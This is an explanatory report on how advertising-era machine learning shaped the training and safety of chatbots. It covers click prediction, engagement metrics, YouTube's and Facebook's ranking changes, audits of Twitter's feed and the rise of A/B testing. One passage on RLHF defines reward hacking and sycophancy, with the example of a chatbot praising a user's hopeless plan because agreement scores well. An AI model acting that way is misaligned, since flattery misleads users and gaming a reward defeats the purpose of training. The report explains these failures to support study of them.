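# How advertising-era objectives and metrics shaped machine learning culture and safety

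## What advertising-era machine learning was, and how inheritance can be shown

In machine learning, programs get better at a task by finding patterns in data, without a person writing out the rules. From about 2000, its largest industrial users were companies that ran search engines, social networks and online shops. They used it to predict what a person would do next, such as click an advertisement, open a link, watch a video to the end or buy a pair of shoes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared about two decades later, and several of the same companies now build them. How much of the older way of working passed into the newer systems is a historical question, and it matters for safety because a product that holds people's attention does not always serve them well.

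### Why clicks suited machine learning

Search advertising illustrates the attraction. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google chose the advertisements shown beside search results. When a user typed a query, the system gathered advertisements whose keywords matched it. An auction then determined which of them appeared, in what order, and what each advertiser would pay for a click, based on the advertisers' bids and a model's estimate of the probability that the user would click on each advertisement. Whether or not the user clicked, the outcome became a new example for the model to learn from.

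The system made many billions of these predictions a day, far too many for people to make. A mistake in any one of them cost very little. The correct answer arrived quickly, and nobody had to be hired to supply it. Because advertisers paid by the click, better predictions were worth money. McMahan and colleagues considered a 1% reduction in their main measure of error large.

Few other businesses had all of this at once. According to *AI-Driven Contextual Advertising* (2022), direct feedback is one of the main reasons AI tends to work well in automated ad buying, and accurate systems are harder to build where results are hard to count and slow to arrive. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) explains that advertising was also among the first areas of creative design to get models that predict quality, because "quality" there could mean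 the click-through rate (CTR), the share of an item's appearances that end in a click.

Recommending posts and products followed the same pattern. *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018), written by Facebook's engineers, divided the company's uses of neural networks into three kinds. It listed personalized feeds, ranking and recommendation first, all based on users' past behaviour. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019) reported that recommendation models took about 79% of the computing cycles used to run AI models in a Facebook data centre. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reported that models for advertising, search ranking, YouTube and the Google Play shop made up 61% of the work on Google's own AI chips in 2016, but only about 25% by 2022. Transformers,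 the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, reached 74% in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the 2016 chip only ran models that were already trained and the 2026 figure covers chips for training, but the shift toward transformers is clear.

### Three habits and their vocabulary

Teams that worked this way for years acquired three habits. They maximized engagement, meaning users' measurable activity in a product: clicks, watch time, reactions, messages sent and return visits. They settled product decisions by A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. For example, a shop might show a random half of its visitors a green "buy" button and the other half an orange one, then keep the one that sells more. They also used records of what users did as training data for the next model.

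The typical product of these habits is the recommender system, software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually based on predictions of the user's behaviour. Streaming services use one to suggest what to watch when a film ends. Recommenders depend heavily on implicit feedback, which is evidence of users' preferences inferred from what they do rather than what they say when asked. For example, a dinner host gets implicit feedback by noticing that the guests finished the potatoes and left the fish.

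Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. A school, for example, uses exam marks because it cannot directly observe how well its pupils understand history. Advertising systems use clicks in the same way. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) states that clicks are often the primary signal of an ad's usefulness in Google's system and others like it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people or systems optimize for it. If the school's budget depends on exam marks, teachers start drilling pupils on old exam papers, and marks can rise without any improvement in understanding.

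### How a chatbot is made

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually train a chatbot. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Many developers now also train the chatbot on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, before releasing it to the public.

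Post-training covers all the stages after the initial training on text, which shape how a language model behaves as an assistant. In Lambert's example, a model without post-training completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with a jumble of dates and web page fragments. A post-trained model gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

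The second model in the recipe is called the reward model. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how highly they would rate a new one, and its score is then used to train another model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model's score is also a proxy, "at best" in Lambert's words, and Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to exam marks. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. A child paid to tidy a bedroom does the same by pushing everything under the bed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A chatbot is sycophantic if it calls a hopeless restaurant plan brilliant when the user is about to put their savings into it. The two can be connected, because agreement gets a high score if the people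 comparing answers prefer to hear that they are right.

### Telling descent from likeness

A recommender optimizes for predicted clicks and a chatbot's post-training optimizes for predicted approval, but that similarity alone is very weak evidence that the second came from the first. John Battelle (2026) reasons in roughly this way in *Advertising Built Generative AI. Now Comes the Remodel*. Battelle asked Google's chatbot Gemini to define generative AI and to explain the feeds of Instagram and TikTok. Both answers described AI drawing on huge amounts of data to deliver content, and Battelle concluded, as a hypothesis, that social media, with advertising behind it, set off the generative AI boom. Machine-learned weather forecasting also finds patterns in huge datasets, so sharing that feature does little to show descent. The essay's observation that the companies behind the feeds have come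 to dominate generative AI is easier to check.

For a century, archaeologists have had to work out why different groups made similar things. *Implications of Nubian-Like Core Reduction Systems in Southern Africa* (Will, Mackay and Phillips, 2015) lists three possible explanations: people moved, ideas or objects moved, or each group invented the thing independently. The paper examines "Nubian" cores, which are stone cores prepared in a distinctive way before a point is struck off. Other researchers had used these cores, known from north-east Africa and Arabia, to trace early human migration. Will and colleagues found 36 cores that fitted the definition at a site in South Africa, far from the others, from a later period and with no clear connection to them. They concluded that the southern toolmakers had invented the method independently.

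Their reasoning is useful here because it describes the evidence each history leaves behind. Contact leaves a continuous trail through space and time, and when people move, they tend to carry over long, elaborate procedures intact. With independent invention, there is a gap in the trail, and only a limited part of the toolkit matches. Unrelated toolmakers also tend to make the same shapes because stone breaks in only so many ways. *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* notes that archaeologists of the early twentieth century made too little allowance for this and read similarity over long distances as a sign that peoples and ideas had spread.

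Mathematics constrains machine learning in much the same way. Anyone who wants to improve a program needs a number to optimize, and there are only a few standard ways to fit a model to yes-or-no outcomes, whether the outcome is a click or a preferred answer. A shared formula is therefore weak evidence of inheritance, while a shared oddity, such as an arbitrary threshold or a peculiar sequence of steps, would be much stronger evidence.

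This report uses three labels to distinguish the possibilities. One is documented transfer, in which records of people, tools or texts show that a practice moved from advertising or recommendation into AI labs. The evidence could be an engineer who ran experiments on a news feed and then set up the same procedure at a lab, a piece of reused code, or a paper that credits recommender research for its method. Jouppi and colleagues describe a small, clear case. Google designed the SparseCore, a component of its AI chips, for the large lookup tables in its recommendation models, and later used it for Transformers as well. This shows that a tool was transferred, but a claim that the aim of maximizing clicks was also transferred would need separate evidence.

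Parallel development means that a similar practice arose separately, either from another source or from the same mathematics. Like inheritance, it has to be shown. The best evidence is an earlier, dated source outside advertising, with citations or careers linking it to the AI labs. Without records of either inheritance or parallel development, a resemblance is only a reason to investigate further.

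Political scientists have terms for how much a piece of evidence proves. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts evidence by what follows when a claim passes or fails a test. Failing a "hoop" test rules a claim out, but passing does not confirm it. For example, if a lab was already using a practice before advertisers were, the lab did not get it from them. A "smoking gun" confirms a claim, but its absence only somewhat weakens it. An internal lab memo crediting a feed-ranking team would be a smoking gun, but companies seldom publish such memos, so the lack of one means little. Hiring a former advertising executive is a "straw in the wind", which is only mildly suggestive. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, but the historical record rarely contains the evidence for it. In a 2019 addendum, Collier adds political scientist Sherry Zaks's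 point that rival explanations do not always exclude each other.

Interviews with the people involved are of limited help in showing inheritance. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with twelve machine learning researchers about industry's effect on their field. One academic complained of reviewers who wanted to reject papers that lacked results on Atari video games, a test that Google's DeepMind laboratory had made fashionable. An industry researcher thought that very few academic projects had changed course. Another, asked whether academics were following industry's papers or arriving at the same questions independently, said "I can't distinguish entirely". The sample was small and Work did not present it as representative, but that last answer is a reason not to treat anyone's recollection as proof.

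### The other possible ancestors

The strongest alternative to advertising as an explanation is the academic benchmark, a fixed task with a public dataset and an agreed score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces its modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, turned from grand claims about artificial intelligence to concrete problems that different teams could attempt on equal terms. Some of the principles go back to a 1959 thesis on recognizing handwritten characters. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with spreading the approach through speech recognition and machine translation. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), an efficient test for speech systems let researchers practise "hill climbing", making a change, checking the score and keeping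 what raises it. They were doing this in the 1980s, before the web existed.

Funders reinforced the habit of judging work by metrics. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that DARPA once funded them without asking for deliverables, and that a demonstration succeeded if it astonished people. One said the attitude changed to "show me the metrics" under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001.

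The most famous success of benchmarks then came in computer vision. In the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe benchmarks of this kind as central to recent progress in deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes the 2012 ImageNet result of AlexNet, a neural network, as the widely acknowledged start of the deep learning era. *Position* (2026) criticises the field for still often judging work by its benchmark numbers.

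This history shows that AI researchers were already chasing numerical scores and did not learn the habit from advertisers. Advertising contributed a different kind of score, based on responses such as clicks. A click brings in money and comes from a person the system is influencing, whereas the label on an ImageNet photograph stays the same however good the program becomes. Claims that machine learning inherited something from advertising are most plausible when they concern scores based on such responses.

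The training method also descends from research on games and control. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimization methods in RLHF to control theory, and the idea of a reward to psychologists' studies of animal behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, had early successes in backgammon and later in Atari games, where the score clearly defines success. Lambert's book describes two experiments that brought in human judgment, neither of which involved advertising. In an early system called TAMER, people scored a program's actions and the program learned from a model of their scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play.

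The last candidate is AI safety research. Lambert and colleagues trace the use of RLHF on language models to work on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values, and in particular to the question of whether learned reward models could handle goals nobody can write as a formula. On this account, the reward model came from people worried about machines pursuing the wrong objective. The same paper discusses recommender systems mainly as a precedent for concerns about whether software should act on the preferences people state or on those their behaviour implies. But the origin of a method doesn't show where the idea for its training data came from. A lab could take trial-and-error learning from game research and the reward model from safety research, and still get the idea of training that model on its customers' clicks from somewhere else.

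## Clicks and watch time as training objectives

Training a model means adjusting it to raise or lower a number called the objective. In advertising, that number comes from clicks, and the path from one person's click to the choice of the next ad is short enough to trace in full.

### From a click to the next ad

The system starts by logging each time an ad appears on someone's screen (an "impression"). It stores the words of the search, the text of the ad, other details of the impression and whether the person clicked. Clicks are easy to record, but people have no button to press for "not interested". In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Facebook's engineers waited a set time after each impression and recorded a "no click" if the person hadn't clicked by then.

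A model then learns from the log to predict clicks. The usual starting point is logistic regression, which adds up evidence and turns the total into a probability. Each feature of the occasion, such as the word "flights" in the search, has a weight, and the model sums the weights of whatever features are present. If the total is z, the predicted probability of a click is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −3 gives about 4.7%. The Google model that McMahan and colleagues described had billions of weights, but a typical example used only a few hundred.

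After each impression, the system compares p with the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. If the model predicted 4.7% and the person clicked, the error is 95.3 points and the relevant weights rise substantially. If the person didn't click, the error is 4.7 points and the weights fall slightly. Most impressions end without a click, so the many small reductions balance the few large increases once the predictions match the real click rate. McMahan and colleagues also adjusted weights based on little evidence faster than well-established ones, which cut their main measure of error by 11.2%.

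Facebook's model had an extra stage, in which decision trees sorted impressions into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. The logistic model then gave each group a weight. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3%.

According to *How Google Determines Which Ads You See*, the auction then ranks the candidate ads by expected revenue, which is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the predicted CTR. Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 for an ad with a predicted CTR of 1%. A thousand impressions should produce 10 clicks, worth $20. A second advertiser bids only $0.50, but its ad has a predicted CTR of 5%. A thousand impressions should produce 50 clicks, worth $25, so the second ad wins.

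This arithmetic only works if the probabilities are right in absolute terms. If the model wrongly put the first ad's CTR at 1.5%, the system would value it at $30 per thousand impressions and show it, but collect only $20. McMahan and colleagues therefore added a step that compares predicted with observed click rates and corrects the predictions. Ling, Deng and colleagues estimated in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* that even a 0.1% gain in accuracy would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in earnings.

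The system logs the outcome for each winning ad and uses it in the next round of training, so the log covers only ads the system chose to show. An ad the model underrates may never be shown enough to correct the mistake, so the system has to show some ads it has little data on. McMahan and colleagues noted that, without strong extra assumptions, this feedback loop makes it impossible to guarantee in theory what their correction step will do.

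Engineers also came to use click models in place of users when testing changes to the system itself. *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool at Microsoft's Bing that replayed old auctions under new rules and used a click model to estimate what people would have clicked on. The tool ran more than 10,000 such jobs a year.

Advertising has one safeguard against worthless clicks. An advertiser whose clicks never lead to sales can lower its bid, and its ads will then appear less often. Ordinary posts in a social media feed lack this safeguard because nobody bids on them.

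### Many actions, one score

A feed also has more than one action to predict. People can like a post, reply to it, share it or just stare at it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the general formula that modern recommender systems use to combine these:

score(u, i) = w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + …

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each f usually predicts how likely the user is to take a particular action on the item, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The ad auction is the special case with a single action, the click, whose weight is the bid.

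In April 2023 Twitter's formula combined weighted predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The predictions come from logs, as they do in advertising, but the weights can't, because logs record how often people reply but not how much a reply is worth to them. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Carroll and colleagues report that platforms typically do so by running A/B tests.

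### YouTube's switch to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put video views above everything else, a priority the company later changed. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, engineers used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. The team then noticed that users were switching from video to video instead of finishing them.

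People decide whether to click on a video before they have seen it, based on its title and thumbnail. Uploaders could get more clicks by improving the thumbnail alone, and in a 2012 post YouTube gave the example of thumbnails showing cleavage. The company began favouring videos that increased the total time viewers then spent on the site, including time on later videos. It soon extended the change to search results, with the slogan "less clicking, more watching".

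Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average time per video had reached 3.95 minutes, up from 2.96 in March 2011. It also reported that views had fallen to about the previous year's level and that total time on the site had also dropped. YouTube's own post said that total viewing time rose immediately. The two accounts agree that people clicked less and spent longer on each video, but they disagree about whether people watched more overall.

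Switching from clicks to watch time took a surprisingly small technical change. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. The first picks a manageable set of candidates from YouTube's huge stock of videos, and the second ranks them. The second network still uses logistic regression on clicked and unclicked videos, but each clicked example is weighted in proportion to the time the person spent watching (acolyer, 2016).

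To see why that works, imagine that YouTube shows a cookery lesson 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for an average of four minutes each. The clicked examples have a total weight of 200, the 950 unclicked ones count once each, and the model learns odds of 200 to 950, or about 0.21. The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes per impression, so the odds are a good estimate of expected watch time as long as clicks are rare. If a video with a lurid thumbnail is also shown 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, but its viewers each watch for only half a minute, it has twice the cookery lesson's click rate (10% compared with 5%) but a quarter of its watch time per impression (0.05 minutes compared with 0.20).

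Watch time was still a proxy for viewers' satisfaction. YouTube's post said that more watching "signals to us that they're happier", and mentioned in the same paragraph that it meant more revenue. But people watch long videos for longer than short ones whether or not they like them more, and they can stay up late watching videos and regret it the next day. Uploaders also adapted to the new measure. Some shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others padded theirs, and YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the measure.

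Critics inside and outside the company objected to the focus on watch time, according to Fortune (2019). In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations again to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was working on another metric, "quality watch time", but had not decided how to calculate it. YouTube's metrics also affected how it paid its staff, so changing a metric changed what employees had reason to work on. YouTube has never published how much weight it gives its satisfaction signals, according to *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a page by OutlierKit, which sells tools to video makers.

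### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook went in nearly the opposite direction in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The public reason was that talking to people one knows is better for well-being than passively watching videos. According to internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, Facebook also had a commercial reason, as comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017.

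*The Wall Street Journal* published the point system from those documents in September 2021. A like was worth one point. A reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to how closely the two people were connected.

A made-up example shows how much such weights matter. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's baby and a 0.5% chance of writing a significant comment on it. Leaving out the multipliers, the photograph's expected score is 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 30, or 0.35. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a post about immigration and a 3% chance of writing a significant comment in the argument under it. The post's expected score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 30, or 0.95. It ranks above the photograph because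 the formula gives significant comments a high weight, whether they are warm or furious.

Facebook's researchers saw this happening. According to the *Journal*, their memos warned of unhealthy effects on news and political posts. Staff at one Polish political party estimated that the change had led them to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on the site did not fall. This counts against the assumption that fixing a metric must reduce engagement, although the weight was only one of many terms in the formula.

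Each of these changes had a sensible motive. YouTube began measuring watch time because viewers could click on a video and then be disappointed by it. Facebook began counting interactions because time spent didn't show whether people were connecting with each other. But the number of interactions doesn't show whether they were pleasant, and neither company could directly observe what its users got out of the product.

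### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers outside the platforms can ask users instead. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, roughly what the person would have seen with the algorithm switched off.

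Participants then rated both sets, shuffled together. They judged which emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and how it changed their view of each side. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

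The table shows the difference the algorithm made relative to the chronological timeline. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings normally vary from tweet to tweet.

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
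| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that 46% of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological timeline. Anger was common even without the algorithm, appearing in 52% of political tweets in the chronological timeline and 62% of those the algorithm chose.

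The last two rows of the table bear most directly on engagement as a proxy for what users want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet participants barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political choices less than the chronological ones. Engagement was therefore a worse proxy for political tweets than for tweets overall. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tested its algorithms for their ability to bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

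The researchers then tried a different objective. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new timeline from the ten highest scorers. This timeline was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, partisan and hostile.

However, most of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The engagement algorithm had shown people more tweets from their political opponents than the chronological timeline did (16% of political tweets against 11%), and ranking by what people said they wanted undid some of that. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the problem, so the problem may not be inherent in the approach. The test was also hard, because there were only about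 20 tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them.

Other limits apply to the whole audit. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They stopped to think about every tweet, which few people do on a phone. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm helps determine whom people follow and what authors write, and both affect the chronological timeline too.

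Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study of the same question, which surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Researchers scored each user on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, then scored the posts in that user's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. This suggests that the gap Milli and colleagues measured wasn't limited to the two weeks they studied in 2023, though it doesn't show that people disliked the posts they saw.

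### Why a well-meaning platform could still get it wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problems with optimizing for clicks and watch time would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness, and not about the money it makes from their attention. In the paper's example, a party guest finishes a bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

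Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 2" has considered preferences, which the model treats as what the user really wants. "System 1" is impulsive. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 decides whether to leave only when system 1 loses interest.

The model has four quantities. The average item is worth v to system 2, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that an item triggers the impulse to continue, and the paper calls this property "moreishness". A session then has two parts, one that system 2 enjoys and one in which it has had enough but system 1 keeps going. The expected benefit to the user, S, and the expected number of items consumed, T, are

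S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no impulsive pull (p = 0), the user consumes 10 items on average and gains 10 units of benefit. If the platform finds content that is more moreish and p rises to 0.9, the session grows to 19 items but the benefit drops to 1. When p reaches 10/11, the session is 20 items long and the user gains nothing. Any further increase in p makes the user quit altogether.

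Alternatively, the platform could leave p at zero and find content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q to 0.95. The session is again 20 items long, but now the benefit is 20. A platform that measures only session length would record the same success in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. The same holds in their example where moreish content is also somewhat more valuable to system 2. In that example, engagement and benefit rise together at first, but then benefit falls as engagement keeps rising. A company could therefore be right for years that increasing engagement helps users before that stops being true.

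The model is theoretical and rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that users correctly estimate how much they'll gain from a visit, that the content doesn't adapt during a session, and that users' considered preferences are the ones that count. But it accounts for people who spend hours on an app and then delete it, which is hard to explain if long sessions always mean satisfied users.

### Feed experiments and court verdicts

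Changing what people see does not necessarily have a lasting effect on what they think. In a paper published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested whether the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram affected users' hostility towards political opponents during the 2020 US election campaign. Milli and colleagues report that the study found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The same group stated the result of a companion study in its title, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*. Research on YouTube has also found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which weakens the popular idea that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers into extremism.

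These results are more consistent with the Twitter audit than they first appear, because the studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt right after reading a particular tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks later. A feed could irritate people every day without changing their politics. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds also can't show what would happen if everyone's changed, because politicians and publishers keep writing for the old algorithm during the experiment. The null results are good evidence against large, quick effects on individual opinion, but they are much less informative about whether people are getting what they want.

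In 2026 American juries considered whether companies are legally responsible for harm to young users. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The case concerned recommendations as well as features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, but that case was mainly about misleading the public on child safety.

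The Los Angeles verdict made engagement-driven design a legal risk for companies. It is weaker scientific evidence than the experiments, because the jury was judging one person's injuries and two companies' conduct and had no reason to estimate how a ranking formula affects the average user.

### The case for engagement

Developers still train on engagement despite these problems, partly because the obvious substitute, paying people to judge quality, has failures of its own. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search for "tom cruise". A paid judge would naturally give the actor's official website a high score, but search logs suggested that people typing his name more often wanted news about him. A judge also can't know whether someone who types "CCN" meant the news channel CNN, whereas the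 searcher knows and reveals it by clicking.

Clicks are also much cheaper than paid judgments, and they come from every user and cover every item, including obscure ones that no survey would reach. They're fairly hard to fake at scale, because shifting a model trained on billions of impressions takes an organized effort. Click fraud shows that people make that effort when there is enough money in it.

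McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a talk that a search engine gets paid for an ad only if the user clicks it, which gives the search engine a reason to show ads that people find relevant. Charging per click improves on charging for every appearance, but it doesn't distinguish a useful ad from a misleading one until advertisers or users react.

Engagement often tracks value. In the Kleinberg model, the two rise together whenever content improves in ways that matter to system 2. Even in the Twitter audit, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall. Milli and colleagues suggest combining engagement data with surveys in smarter ways rather than abandoning it.

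### Asking users instead

Few people answer surveys, so a platform may have thousands of clicks from a user and no survey responses. In 2021, Milli and others proposed a statistical model that treats an item's value to the user as a hidden quantity and uses the scarce survey answers to learn how much each kind of engagement reveals about it. In 2024, Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed looking at when users return to the platform. This makes sense in the Kleinberg model because system 2 decides whether to open the app, even if system 1 decides when to close it.

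Platforms also offer controls, such as a "see less often" button. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use them and that they often don't work. Their own system, CTRL-Rec, lets a user write a request in ordinary language, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". It then adds one more term to the scoring formula, a prediction of how well each item would satisfy the request:

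new score = old score + w × (predicted fit with the request)

The predictions come from a large language model. Running it on every item for every request would be too slow on a platform with billions of posts, so the researchers used it to make predictions for a sample of requests and films in advance, then trained a smaller model to reproduce them. Each new request then needs only one quick computation, which can influence both which items the system considers and how it ranks them.

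The researchers tried this with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Participants felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and engagement didn't fall. The sample was very small and made up of film enthusiasts, and people choose a film much more deliberately than they scroll through a feed. Still, the study suggests that people will say what they want if a system makes it easy and then acts on it.

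The Stanford team built a similar tool, a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed according to values the user has chosen. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, warned that the extension could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes. The same problem appeared when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference.

If an objective includes a term for what users say, someone still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to what they do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform could set that weight, or possibly let users set it themselves. If platforms choose it the way they choose their other weights, they'll run an A/B test and measure the effect on engagement.

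## A/B tests as the basis for release decisions

The results of A/B tests often surprise the people who built the product. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the line of text below them. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that nobody acted on the idea for more than six months because nobody thought it important. Then a developer noticed that it would be easy to code and tried it on a random share of users. Within hours an alarm went off because the new version was earning too much money, which usually means a fault such as double billing. In this case there was no fault, and the longer headlines had raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

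### From random assignment to launch

An A/B test begins by splitting users into two groups at random. Software typically scrambles each user's ID into a number and uses that number to choose a version, so the same person sees the same version on every visit. Because the choice doesn't depend on anything else about the person, with enough users the two groups start out alike, even in ways the company doesn't measure.

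Comparisons without random assignment can mislead badly. Kohavi and colleagues point out that Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more crashes and error messages are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more crashes and errors, and also have more reason to keep paying.

The company then records what both groups do and compares the averages. Suppose a search engine shows 2 million users the old ad layout and 2 million the new one. In the first group 40,000 people click on an ad (2.00%), and in the second 40,800 do (2.04%). The difference is 0.04 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much two identical groups of this size would differ by chance, is about 0.014 points. Companies commonly treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance produces one that large only 5% of the time. This difference is nearly three standard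 errors, so the company launches the new layout.

Before running a test, a company has to decide what counts as an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues call this measure the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. The effect of a change on the OEC has to show up during the test, which usually lasts a week or two, and the company has to believe that raising the OEC causes the long-term results it wants. Profit is a poor choice, since a company can increase it for a while by raising prices. Revenue alone would reward covering the page with ads, so Bing weighs it against other measures, such as how often people come back. Companies also set "guardrail" metrics, such as the crash rate, which a change must not worsen even if it greatly improves the other metrics.

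The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is a proxy metric. An ordinary A/B test shows precisely how much a change moved the OEC, but not whether the OEC still tracks the company's real goal.

### Why tests displaced expert opinion

Companies came to trust tests largely because their experts kept guessing wrong. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. At Bing and Google, where engineers had already made most of the easy gains, the figure for some metrics was about 10–20%. An idea that helped users in a way nobody measured would count as a failure, but the experts had usually picked the metric themselves and expected to improve it.

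Tests also gave junior staff a way to overrule senior ones. Greg Linden, an engineer at Amazon, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president objected that it would distract people from paying, and Linden's managers told him to stop. He ran a test anyway, and the feature won by so much that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money by leaving it off. Experimenters dismissively call deciding without tests following the HiPPO, or "highest paid person's opinion".

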